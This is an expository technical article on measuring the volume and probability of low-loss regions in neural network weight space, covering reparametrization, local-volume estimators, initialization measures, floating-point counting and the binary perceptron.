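Such a change leaves the learning coefficient λ the same but alters the constant that multiplies the power of ε, so it can reverse which of two regions with the same λ is larger at a fixed tolerance.

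Dinh and colleagues raised the problem in a debate about flat minima, which are minima surrounded by a wide region of nearly constant loss. Many researchers had linked flatness to generalization, meaning good performance on data outside the training set. They drew a loss curve over one parameter, with several minima of roughly equal curvature, and stretched or compressed the parameter axis around one of them. Stretching the axis by a factor of 10 divides the curvature at the minimum by 100. That minimum became much flatter or sharper than the others, although every network along the curve still made the same predictions. Dinh and colleagues concluded that a link between flatness and generalization has no meaning until someone specifies the parametrization. Practitioners change the parametrization when they use weight normalization, a common technique that replaces a vector of weights with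 a scale and a direction.

*On the curvature of the loss landscape* disputes how Dinh and colleagues made the comparison. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) argues that they measured both versions of the network against one shared space, when each flatness measure belongs to its own parameter space. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, give a general recipe for avoiding such inconsistencies. They start from a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles at each point w, which one can write as a matrix G(w). The metric determines a volume element,

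dV = √(det G(w)) dw,

and Lebesgue measure is the special case in which G is the identity matrix everywhere. Most people leave this metric out of their formulas and then forget to transform it when they change coordinates. If we do transform it, all volumes stay the same. In the coordinates p and b, the transformed metric multiplies each small area by 1/(3a²), and the two pieces of the band again have areas of 0.139 each.

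Kristiadi and colleagues also measured how large the discrepancy can be. They computed a score for comparing Bayesian models that depends partly on the local volume around the trained weights. The score was −212.7 in the original coordinates and −227.1 when they rewrote the same network with weight normalization and ignored the metric. The part of the score that measures fit was −143.4 both times. The scores are natural logarithms, so the difference is a factor of roughly a million. Part of the difference arises because weight normalization adds redundant parameters.

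This recipe makes volumes consistent but doesn't determine which coordinates should have the identity metric. Kristiadi and colleagues stress that any correctly transformed metric gives consistent answers, so consistency is no reason to prefer Lebesgue measure on a and b over Lebesgue measure on p and b. The training method may provide a better reason. Plain gradient descent on a and b takes the steepest direction as measured by ordinary distance in a and b, and gradient descent on p and b would follow a different path. For a network trained by plain gradient descent on its raw weights, ordinary volume in those weights at least matches the geometry of the steps. The match is weaker for Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients and so implies a different metric.

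### Small differences in width

Doubling the width of a square multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the width of a cube multiplies its volume by 8. In n dimensions, doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 2^n, one factor of 2 for each dimension. For a network with a million weights, 2^n is about 10^301,030, and widening the region by only 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10^4,321.

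Two minima that look almost equally wide in a plot can differ enormously in volume, depending on how many directions differ in width. If only 1,000 of a million directions are twice as wide, the volume is larger by a factor of 2^1,000, or about 10^301.

### How to estimate the volume around one network

The full low-loss region often has infinite volume and a complicated shape, so researchers usually measure only part of it. They start from one trained network, choose a cutoff for the loss and include every point they can reach in a straight line from the trained weights without the loss exceeding the cutoff. Mathematicians call such a region star-shaped, and Scherlis and Belrose call its measure the local volume of the network.

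To estimate it, one draws a direction at random, with all directions equally likely, and moves the weights along it until the loss reaches the cutoff. The distance travelled is the radius r in that direction. If the radius were the same in every direction, the region would be a ball with volume ωₙrⁿ, where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For other shapes, we can divide the region into thin cones that start at the trained weights. The volume of each cone is proportional to the n-th power of its length, so the volume of the whole region is

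V = ωₙ × (average of rⁿ over all directions).

In practice, one averages rⁿ over a few hundred or a few thousand random directions.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) derives an exact formula for the local volume in the two-weight network. At ε = 0.01, the local volume around the point (1, 1) is 0.243. The radius is only 0.07 along the diagonal, where the loss rises fastest, but it reaches 1.18 in the direction where a straight line stays within the band the furthest. The local volume is also 0.243 around (10, 0.1) and every other point on the hyperbola. The band is infinite, but its local volume is finite everywhere because a straight line soon leaves the band.

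In high dimensions, unlike in two, the largest radius dominates the average because each radius is raised to the n-th power. Fan and colleagues' standard network for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, has about 235,000 weights. If one sampled direction has a radius 1% larger than another, it contributes about 10^1,016 times as much to the average. The logarithm of the estimate is therefore almost exactly n times the logarithm of the largest radius in the sample, plus a constant.

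The largest radius in the sample is usually much smaller than the largest radius of the region. Scherlis and Belrose explain why with an ellipsoid. The square of the radius in a typical random direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-axes, but the volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger. Suppose the half-axes have length 1 in half of the dimensions and length 100 in the rest. A typical radius is then about 1.4, but a ball with the same volume has a radius of 10. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical sample underestimates the volume by a factor of about 10^849.

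The estimator is unbiased, so its average over infinitely many samples would be correct. That average depends on extremely rare directions, and for real networks Scherlis and Belrose expect the estimate to be millions of orders of magnitude too small. The probability of overestimating by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^(−m), so the estimate is best read as a lower bound on the local volume, which is only part of the low-loss region. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often, and they also replace Lebesgue measure with a Gaussian.

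*Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) fixes a distance from the trained weights and estimates how much low-loss volume there is at that distance, counting points with lower loss more heavily. This method doesn't need to search for an edge. The result still depends on the coordinates, because they determine which points are equally far away.

### Networks trained to do badly on new data

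Huang, Emam and colleagues introduced the estimator in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019). They wanted to know why training so rarely ends at weights that fit the training data but fail on new data. To find such weights, they "poisoned" the training by adding a loss term that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks still classify the original training data correctly.

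Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on photographs of house numbers. The normal and poisoned versions both reached 100% training accuracy, but on test images the normal one reached 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. The researchers then estimated local volumes using 3,000 random directions and a loss cutoff of 0.1. The volumes around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. Local volume also correlated strongly with test accuracy at other cutoffs.

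The gap in volume looks smaller when expressed as a difference in radius. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 269,722 weights on a different set of images. In a network of that size, a difference in radius of about 9% changes the volume by 10,000 orders of magnitude. The estimator's errors can be much larger than this, so the comparison depends on both estimates being too low by similar amounts. Huang and colleagues ended by asking how "volume" should be defined in a space where rescaling the weights can leave the network unchanged.

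### More data, smaller volume

Poisoned networks are an extreme comparison, since ordinary training would never produce them. Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. They used 500 random directions per network and a loss cutoff of 0.1 for most tasks, but 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are typically much smaller. Measuring each volume took 50,000 passes over the data, one for each of 100 distances along each direction.

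They first repeated the poisoning experiment on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The poisoned networks again had smaller volumes, except for a few lightly poisoned ones on CIFAR-10. The difference was often noticeable when the mislabelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original training set.

Next they trained networks on subsets of different sizes and measured all the volumes using the loss on a small subset. When that subset was 60 MNIST examples, networks trained on only those examples had larger volumes than networks trained on all 60,000, but classified only 67.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.7%. Here the better networks had smaller volumes, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. Additional data shrank the volume whether the labels were right or wrong, although wrong labels shrank it more.

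On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the same order held at every size that Fan and colleagues tested. Whichever subset they used for the loss, the networks trained on that subset had larger volumes than those trained on more data. The volumes also fell in a regular way as the data grew. If d is the number of training examples, the largest radius followed a power law,

r_max ∝ d^α,

over three orders of magnitude in d. For fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, α was −0.18 on MNIST and −0.34 on CIFAR-10. For convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, it was −0.09 and −0.23. With α = −0.18, ten times as much data reduces the largest radius by about a third. Since the volume varies as the n-th power of this radius, it falls by about 43,000 orders of magnitude.

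Fan and colleagues expected volumes to shrink as examples are added, because a change of weights that doesn't change the loss on old examples may raise it on new ones. But volumes don't always shrink when the loss is an average over examples, and the team constructed an exception by adding data in which some classes were much more common than others. Lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 also changed the exponent α on MNIST from −0.18 to −0.26, so each value of α applies to a particular cutoff and not to the minimum in general.

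Two tasks, separating points on a two-dimensional "swiss roll" and arithmetic modulo 97, did not fit the pattern. With enough training data, the trained networks sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on still more data, and no power law appeared. The differences between networks were about as large as the variation between random seeds. In modular arithmetic, extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data) greatly improved test accuracy while the volume shrank steadily.

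Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima of the same kind could together occupy more volume than one large minimum, in which case training could still favour large volumes overall. Measuring local volumes cannot test this, because each measurement covers only the region around a single network. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) draws a similar distinction between the volume of low-loss basins, which Fan and colleagues measure, and the volume of all weights that fit the training data and generalize well.

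### Scaling by filter norms changes the measure

For most of their figures, Fan and colleagues scaled the random directions using filter normalization, so those figures are not ordinary volumes. A filter is a group of weights used together, such as the small grid that a convolutional network slides across an image. The researchers multiplied each weight's component in a random direction by the norm of that weight's filter or layer, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in that group. Groups with large weights therefore receive large perturbations.

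Multiplying the n₁ weights of one layer by a positive number s and dividing the n₂ weights of the next layer by s leaves the output of a ReLU network without biases unchanged. By the formula in Dinh and colleagues' proof, this rescaling multiplies volumes by s^(n₁−n₂). The factor is 1 in the two-weight example, where each layer has one weight, but most networks have layers of unequal size. Filter normalization is meant to treat networks that compute the same function alike, and it cancels this factor.

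However, normalizing the weights makes the unit of volume differ from one network to another. To recover the ordinary volume, we have to multiply the normalized volume by the product of the norms used for all n weights. For the MNIST network with about 235,000 weights, increasing every norm by 1% makes the ordinary volume 10^1,016 times as large for the same normalized volume. Within one network, normalization is only a linear change of coordinates, but it can change the result of a comparison between two networks.

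Fan and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment without the normalization. The order of the volumes stayed the same, but the results varied more between runs and α changed from −0.18 to −0.09. With the new α, ten times as much data reduces the volume by about 20,000 orders of magnitude instead of 43,000. One possible reason is that networks trained on more data have larger weights, so a region of a given ordinary width is narrower relative to them.

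## The initialization distribution as the measure

If we use the initialization distribution as the reference measure, the size of a region is the probability that a fresh draw of random weights lands in it. The whole weight space then has size 1, so no region has infinite size and we don't have to restrict the weights to a box. The probability of a tolerance band is the fraction of untrained networks that would already be good enough, which anyone could in principle estimate by repeatedly drawing weights and computing the loss. Yudkowsky's score for a band with probability P is −log₂ P bits.

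Changing coordinates also does less harm. If we describe the two-weight network by p = a³ instead of a, we can draw a as before and cube it, so every piece of the band keeps its probability. Programmers do define the distribution in terms of particular coordinates, the raw weights, but that choice is part of the training procedure and isn't made by the person measuring the target. We still have to choose a distribution, and the common ones can assign the target very different probabilities.

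### The spread of the initial weights

Most initialization schemes draw each weight independently, either from a Gaussian centred on zero or from a uniform distribution on an interval around zero. The spread matters most, and it depends on the width of the layer. A unit with m inputs adds up m products of a weight and an input, so if each weight has variance v, the variance of the sum is mv times the mean squared input. With v = 1, a layer with 1,000 inputs makes a typical signal about 30 times larger, and ten such layers make it 10^15 times larger. Setting v = 1/m keeps the signal at the same size.

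Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, investigated why gradient descent from random starting weights had worked so badly for deep networks. For a layer with m inputs and k outputs, the Glorot scheme gives the weights a variance of 2/(m + k), a compromise between keeping signals stable in the forward pass and gradients stable in the backward pass. Kaiming He's scheme uses 2/m for ReLU networks, because a ReLU removes about half of the mean squared signal. The documentation for *torch.nn.init* (2019), part of the widely used PyTorch library, gives a Gaussian and a uniform version of each scheme. A uniform distribution from −r to r has variance r²/3, so the two Glorot versions have the same variance when r = √(6/(m + k)). Under He's scheme, weights have a standard deviation of 0.045 in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 0.014 in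 a layer with 10,000.

Biases often start at exactly zero. The initialization distribution then gives probability zero to any region where some bias is never zero, however large the region's volume. Training usually moves the biases, so measuring the region around a trained network requires a distribution that gives some spread to the biases as well as the weights.

### From 2.7% to 3 × 10^−41

Suppose that both weights of the two-weight network come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The band at ε = 0.01 contains the points where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so we need the distribution of the product z = ab. *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal* (2021) gives its density, which for independent weights is

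K₀(|z|/σ²) / (πσ²).

Here K₀ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that becomes infinite at zero and falls off roughly exponentially. Substituting u = z/σ² gives the probability of the band:

P = (1/π) × (integral of K₀(u) from u = 0.9/σ² to u = 1.1/σ²).

For σ = 1, the integral runs from 0.9 to 1.1, where K₀ is about 0.42, and P is 2.7%. For σ = 0.1, it runs from 90 to 110. *On a new Sheffer class of polynomials related to normal product distribution* (2018) gives the approximation K₀(u) ≈ √(π/(2u))·e^(−u) for large u. The factor e^(−u) is at most e^(−90) over this range, so P falls to 3.4 × 10^−41.

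| Standard deviation σ | Probability of the band | Yudkowsky's score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 × 10^−41 | 134 |
| 0.25 | 5.4 × 10^−8 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.29% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.30% | 8.4 |

The band's closest points to the origin are near (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95). With σ = 0.1, a draw reaches them only if both weights are about 9.5 standard deviations from zero. With σ = 10, most draws land far from the origin, where the band is thin. The probability of landing in the band peaks at about 3.0%, when σ is near 1.3. A uniform distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 extends only from −0.17 to 0.17, so the band has zero probability under it.

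Three common ways of initializing the same network give probabilities of drawing low-loss weights that differ by up to a factor of 14. Both layers have one input and one output, so Glorot's variance is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The Gaussian version of Glorot's scheme gives a probability of 2.7%, and the uniform version, which draws from −√3 to √3, gives 3.7%. PyTorch's default, which the research group EleutherAI describes as a uniform distribution scaled by 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs, draws from −1 to 1 here and gives 0.26%.

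The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for all the Gaussians in the table because their densities are smooth and positive near the hyperbola. Knowing λ is little help in predicting the probability at a realistic tolerance. For σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limiting formula gives 3 × 10^−44, which is more than a thousand times too small because the density changes enormously across the band.

Training can reliably reach the target band even when the initialization is very unlikely to start there. Gradient flow fails only from starting points on the line a = −b, which has probability zero under a Gaussian. With σ = 0.1, the target has probability 3.4 × 10^−41 and its basin has probability 1. By Flint's criterion, the target is far smaller relative to its basin at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1, although the loss and the gradient flow are the same.

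A large number of weights doesn't make the band improbable either. A network with 100 hidden units has 200 weights and computes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a₁₀₀b₁₀₀)x. With variance 1/m, the standard deviation is 1 for the first layer and 0.1 for the second. The output at x = 1 is a sum of 100 independent products, each with variance 0.01, so its distribution is close to a standard Gaussian. The output falls between 0.9 and 1.1 about 4.8% of the time, more often than that of the two-weight network with σ = 1.

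Adding training examples usually changes the probability of drawing low-loss weights much more than adding weights does. If a network had an independent 4.8% chance of fitting each of 1,000 examples, it would fit all of them with probability about 10^(−1,315). This is only an illustration, because real outputs are far from independent. There are also exceptions to the general pattern. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in one theoretical model, the probability of drawing weights with a training loss below any fixed ε stays above a positive constant as the model's size parameter d goes to infinity.

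### High-dimensional draws land in a thin shell

*Willie Sutton and the multivariate normal distribution* (2011) explains that in high dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian land in a thin shell some distance from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin. In n dimensions, the density at distance r is proportional to e^(−r²/2), while the amount of space at that distance grows like r^(n−1). The probability of landing near distance r depends on the product of the two, which peaks sharply at r = √(n − 1).

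The norm of a million standard Gaussian weights is most likely to be almost exactly 1,000. In any high dimension, the norm has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so 99.998% of these draws lie in the shell of norms between 997 and 1,003. *Thin shell phenomenon* (2025) states a theorem that bounds how much the norm of n weights fluctuates around √n by a constant independent of n. The theorem covers uniform weights as well as Gaussian ones, provided that the weights are independent and have a mean square of 1.

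Outside the shell, probabilities collapse. The chance that the norm exceeds a multiple c of √n, with c greater than 1, is roughly

e^(−n(c² − 1 − ln c²)/2).

With n = 1,000,000 and c = 1.1, the exponent is about −9,690. After a small correction for the factor in front, the probability is about 10^(−4,211). A norm at least 10% below 1,000 is even rarer, with probability about 10^(−4,502), although the density is higher closer to the origin.

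The region with norms between 1,100 and 1,200 has 10^79,181 times the volume of the ball of radius 1,000. Half of all draws land in that ball, but essentially none have norms between 1,100 and 1,200. A target in that region can therefore have far more volume than any set of weights with norms near 1,000 and still have a negligible probability.

In a real network, each layer has its own initialization spread and therefore its own shell. If training makes all the weights of a large layer 10% bigger, the layer leaves its shell. Random perturbations don't bring it back, because a random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the line towards the origin, so a step along it increases the norm. Larger weights are therefore rarer under a measure built from the initialization distribution, even if the network's outputs remain the same.

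### A probability for one trained network

These probabilities are too small to estimate by drawing networks and counting successes. Scherlis and Belrose instead start from a trained network and measure the region around it. The region is star-shaped, as in the previous section's volume estimates. They call its measure the local volume, even when that measure is a probability.

To weight the region by a Gaussian, they keep the division into thin cones but replace the volume of each cone with its probability. Let w be the trained weights, ρ the Gaussian density, Sₙ the surface area of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and r(u) the distance to the edge of the region in direction u. The local volume is then

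Sₙ × (average over u of the integral of ρ(w + tu)·t^(n−1) from t = 0 to t = r(u)).

The Gaussian is centred on zero, like the initial weights, not on w. If the cost never reaches the cutoff in some direction u, r(u) is infinite, but the integral stays finite because ρ eventually falls much faster than t^(n−1) grows. Weights attached to pixels that are always blank therefore no longer give the region an infinite size.

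A Gaussian measure can also give different probabilities to low-loss regions of equal volume. At ε = 0.01, the local volume in the two-weight example was 0.243 everywhere on the hyperbola. Under standard Gaussian weights, the region around (1, 1) has a probability between 0.4% and 1.35%. In the region around (10, 0.1), the first weight, a, is always above 4.4, so the region's probability is below 0.0003%. The networks at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but a random draw is more than a thousand times as likely to land in the region around (1, 1) as in the one around (10, 0.1).

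Scherlis and Belrose mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the trained network as their cost function, rather than the training loss. For each input, the trained network gives each possible output i a probability pᵢ, and the perturbed network gives it qᵢ. The divergence is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all outputs, averaged over a set of inputs and measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the trained network gives two outputs 50% each and the perturbed one gives them 57% and 43%, the divergence is about 0.01 nats.

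This cost function can be calculated without correct answers and is always zero at the trained weights, so the starting point is a true minimum even if training stopped early. It also excludes networks that perform equally well but give different predictions. Scherlis and Belrose expect this stricter condition to make the region more compact and a straight-line estimate more accurate. They acknowledge that loss is more directly connected to some versions of the volume hypothesis, the claim that training finds solutions that generalize mainly because those solutions fill more of the low-loss part of weight space.

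### Sampling the flat directions more often

Random directions usually miss the few long ones that account for most of the local volume. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with a preconditioner, a matrix P that stretches the flat directions and shrinks the steep ones. They draw a direction u uniformly, compute v = Pu, and measure the radius along v. They divide the contribution by |v|ⁿ to correct for oversampling some directions. P has determinant 1, so it doesn't change volumes, and the estimate remains unbiased.

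If the region were an exact ellipsoid under ordinary volume, the ideal preconditioner P would be the inverse square root of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the cost), rescaled to have determinant 1. Every sample would then give the exact volume. For real networks, candidate preconditioners are easy to compare. An estimate is very unlikely to be much too high, so the preconditioner that gives the largest estimate is the most accurate.

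To Scherlis and Belrose's surprise, preconditioning with the full Hessian made little difference on their smallest network, while using only its diagonal worked much better. The running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer stores during training worked about as well as the diagonal. These averages are available for networks of any size, so Scherlis and Belrose used them for the larger models.

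### Three networks, one of them a language model

They tested the method on a network with 4,810 weights trained on handwritten digits, a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, and Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They computed the divergence on 773 images of digits, 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and 20 passages of text, none of them used for training. Unless they state otherwise, the cutoff is 0.01 nats and each estimate uses 100 directions.

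For Pythia 31M, they estimate that a draw from the initialization distribution lands in the region around the trained network with probability

1 / 10^(3.6 × 10^8),

or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Spread over all the weights, this is a factor of about 10^12 per weight, or nearly 39 bits.

The estimated local volume falls during training. For Pythia, it drops quickly at first and then declines smoothly, roughly exponentially. Preconditioning raises the estimates modestly without changing the curve's shape. Scherlis and Belrose expected a decline because they interpret the negative logarithm of local volume as a description length, the amount of information needed to specify the network's behaviour given the initialization distribution. On that interpretation, specifying a network that has learned more takes more information.

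Scherlis and Belrose trained one classifier normally and "poisoned" another with a loss term that rewards mistakes on a separate set of images, following Huang and colleagues. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger local volume, apparently because the extra term slowed its learning. At around 30,000 steps, its performance on new images began to differ sharply from its performance on the poison set, and its local volume fell below that of the normal network. The final difference also appeared when they computed the divergence on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. The preconditioned estimates are the better evidence for this difference, because without preconditioning a single outlying direction dominated the estimate for the normal network.

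### An exponent close to its maximum

For Pythia, the region's local volume follows a rough power law in the cutoff, with an exponent of about n/2, where n is the number of weights. The same holds for the classifier between 10^(−5) and 10^(−2) nats. The exponent would be n/2 if the loss rose quadratically in every direction. Dividing Pythia's cutoff by 10 adds about 15 million zeros to the 360 million after the probability's decimal point, an increase of only 4%.

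This result needs explaining because estimates of the learning coefficient for real networks are well below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the divergence may have fewer flat directions than the training loss. The Gaussian may instead be responsible, since it limits how much measure a flat direction can contribute. To test this, they propose replacing the Gaussian weighting with a quadratic penalty in the cost.

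The exponent could also be an artifact of the estimator. Suppose the cost is the sum of the squares of half the weights and doesn't depend on the other half. The true exponent is then n/4. But a random direction has about equal components in both halves, so the cost at distance r is close to r²/2 and reaches ε at r = √(2ε). Almost every sample therefore shrinks like ε^(n/2), and a few thousand samples would give an exponent of n/2. A preconditioner would correct the error only if it found enough of the flat directions.

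Extreme cutoffs cause other problems. At 10 nats or more, where the language model's predictions are nearly useless, the preconditioned estimates fall below the simple ones. At 10^(−6) nats, the poisoned classifier's estimated local volume drops sharply, but only because the search for the edge of the region runs out of numerical precision.

### What the 360 million zeros leave out

The true local volume of Pythia 31M is probably larger than the estimate, and Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how much larger. Even so, the exponent's order of magnitude is hard to change. If the effective radius were ten times the estimate, the probability would rise by 31 million orders of magnitude, because the model has 31 million dimensions, but it would still have about 330 million zeros after the decimal point. To halve the number of zeros, the effective radius would have to be about 600,000 times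 the estimate.

A more serious limitation is that the estimate covers only one region of networks that behave like one trained model. Other regions contain networks that behave identically, since reordering the units of a hidden layer leaves the output unchanged. A layer with 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 orderings, which is negligible next to 360 million orders of magnitude. Networks with equally low loss but different predictions could matter far more. Nobody has counted them for a language model, so the probability of drawing some network as good as Pythia 31M could be vastly higher than the probability of drawing one from this region. The negative logarithm of this region's probability, about 1.2 billion bits, is therefore not Yudkowsky's score for the training run. Calculating that score would require the measure of all networks that rank at least as high as the trained one.

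EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, later applied the same estimator to small random networks with different depths, activation functions and weight scales. It found no tendency for deeper networks or networks with larger weights to have smaller local volumes, although they should have if a small local volume means a complex function. The group also trained networks on modular addition, and the networks' volumes generally fell. ReLU networks and networks with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks eventually generalized after first memorizing their training data.

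*Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* uses sequential Monte Carlo to avoid relying on lucky directions. The method moves a population of random points step by step towards lower loss while keeping them at a fixed distance from the trained weights. The loss includes a penalty on large weights, equivalent to an origin-centred Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 50, which is nearly flat on the scale of ordinary initial weights. In networks with about 2,500 weights, the low-loss volume shrank most within an inner range of distances and changed much less further out, a difference that could not be seen from a single number for the whole region. The volume in the inner range shrank more when examples with different labels were more thoroughly mixed.

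### When training doesn't start from random weights

Much of today's training starts from a pretrained network, meaning one already trained on a broad range of data. A natural initialization distribution is then a narrow Gaussian around the pretrained weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) uses one with a standard deviation of 0.001 and defines the solution density δ(m) as the probability that a random perturbation raises a model's score on a task by at least m.

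Gan and Isola perturbed Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights and found that solution density rose steadily with model size. Better settings were rare enough around the small models to justify a search by gradient descent, but random guessing found them readily around the largest. These perturbations also lie in a thin shell. For a model with 7 billion weights, nearly all of them have a length of about 84, so solution density describes weights at that distance and gives little information about weights closer to the centre.

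An experiment with a much smaller network shows how strongly solution density depends on the weights being perturbed. Gan and Isola trained the network to continue simple curves, then drew 1,000 perturbations and looked for ones that continued a straight line well. Around untrained weights, the perturbations barely changed the output and did not reach good solutions. After pretraining on many types of curve, good solutions were common. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so the perturbations could not improve it. A low solution density can therefore mean either that good weights are rare nearby or that there is no room for improvement.

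Gan and Isola also turned random guessing into a training method. They draw up to 5,000 random perturbations of a model's weights, keep the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and let those 50 vote on each answer. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but disputed the geometric explanation. They left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random number to the model's raw score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), using a different set of random numbers for each voter. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for perturbing all the weights. With 5,000 perturbations for each method, the difference was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

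The success of the voting method is therefore weak evidence that specialist networks are common near the pretrained weights, although Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure there. The solution densities don't depend on voting, but they include any weights that improve the score, and Gan and Isola acknowledge that some of the gains come from better answer formatting. A region of higher-scoring weights can be large simply because many small changes in the output raise the score.

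## Counting the weight settings a computer can store

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network has only finitely many possible weight settings. With 16 bits per weight, a network with N weights has at most 2^(16N) settings. We can therefore measure a low-loss set by counting the storable settings it contains, then divide that count by the total number of storable settings to get the set's share.

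Under this counting measure, only the empty set has size zero, so a target with even one storable zero-loss setting has positive size. By contrast, the whole hyperbola ab = 1 has zero area. Counting also limits Yudkowsky's score to 16N bits for N weights of 16 bits each, because the smallest nonempty target is a single setting.

### Exact solutions depend on the grid

Suppose both weights of the two-weight network must be multiples of 1/4 between −2 and 2. Each weight has 17 possible values, which gives 289 pairs. If a = i/4 and b = j/4, where i and j are whole numbers from −8 to 8, zero loss requires ij = 16. The positive solutions are (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2), and reversing both signs gives three more. The tolerance band at ε = 0.01 also includes ij = 15, which adds (3, 5), (5, 3) and their negatives. So 6 of the 289 pairs have exactly zero loss and 10 lie in the band.

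The table repeats the count for other grids. All except the first cover the range from −2 to 2.

| Allowed values of each weight | Pairs | Exactly zero loss | In the band at ε = 0.01 | Band's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Multiples of 0.3 | 169 | 0 | 12 | 7.1% |
| Multiples of 0.25 | 289 | 6 | 10 | 3.5% |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 1,681 | 6 | 66 | 3.9% |
| Multiples of 0.01 | 160,801 | 10 | 5,588 | 3.5% |

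The number of exact solutions depends on which values the weights can take. If the weights must be multiples of 0.3, there are none, because every product is a multiple of 0.09 and 1 is not. If each weight must be −1 or 1, half of all settings are exact solutions. The share of settings in the band stabilizes as the grid gets finer. On the finest grid it is 3.475%, compared with 3.470% of the area.

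Volume predicts the count because, if a grid with spacing h is shifted by a random amount along each of N axes, the average number of grid points in any region of volume V is exactly V/h^N. The count for a single grid stays close to this average if the region is wide compared with h in every direction, but a thin region can contain many more points or none. At a = 1 the band is only 0.2 wide, so the close match for multiples of 0.25 was partly luck. A set with no volume contains zero grid points on average, however fine the grid.

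### Floating-point numbers crowd around zero

Few networks store their weights on an evenly spaced grid during training. The common 32-bit floating-point format, float32, is a binary version of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, 8 for a power of two and 23 for the digits. Between one power of two and the next there are 2^23, or about 8.4 million, evenly spaced numbers. The interval from 1/4 to 1/2 therefore contains as many numbers as the interval from 1 to 2, although it is a quarter as long. Almost half of all finite float32 numbers lie between −1 and 1.

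Counting these numbers is roughly like measuring each weight w with a density proportional to 1/|w|, or measuring length on a logarithmic scale. For a given positive a, the values of b in the band run from 0.9/a to 1.1/a, which is log₂(1.1/0.9), or about 0.29, of a doubling. The positive float32 numbers cover about 255 doublings if we count the very smallest ones as one doubling. Half of the possible values of b have the wrong sign, so the band's share is about 0.29/(2 × 255), or 0.057%. Allowing for the even spacing within each doubling, and for values of a so extreme that no available b falls in the band, lowers it to about 0.055%.

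If we count only pairs in the box where both weights lie between −2 and 2, the share falls further, to about 0.0018%. The band fills 3.5% of the same box by area, nearly 2,000 times as much. More than 99% of the float32 pairs in the box include a weight smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, and hardly any of those pairs have a product near 1. Sampling from this measure would mean filling each weight with random bits, which no common initialization scheme does.

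Computers also round the results of their calculations. In float32, ab equals 1 exactly only when both weights are powers of two, which gives 510 pairs. But if a = 3 and b is the float32 number nearest to 1/3, the true product is 1 + 2^−25, which the computer rounds to 1, giving a computed loss of zero. The settings with a computed loss of zero therefore form a very thin tolerance band.

### An enormous number can be a tiny share

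The binary perceptron is a standard model in which we can calculate both the number of solutions and their share of all weight settings. It is a single unit with N weights, each −1 or 1, that outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its N inputs. Each of P random input patterns has a randomly chosen label, and a solution is a weight setting for which the unit outputs all P labels correctly.

*Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (Huang, Wong and Kabashima, 2013) gives a formula for the average number of solutions. Any given weight setting has an even chance of classifying each random pattern correctly, so it classifies all P patterns correctly with probability 2^(−P). N binary weights have 2^N settings, so the average number of solutions is 2^(N−P). With 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, the average is 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150. That is far more than the number of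 atoms in the observable universe, but random guessing would in practice never find a solution, because solutions make up only 2^(−500) of all settings.

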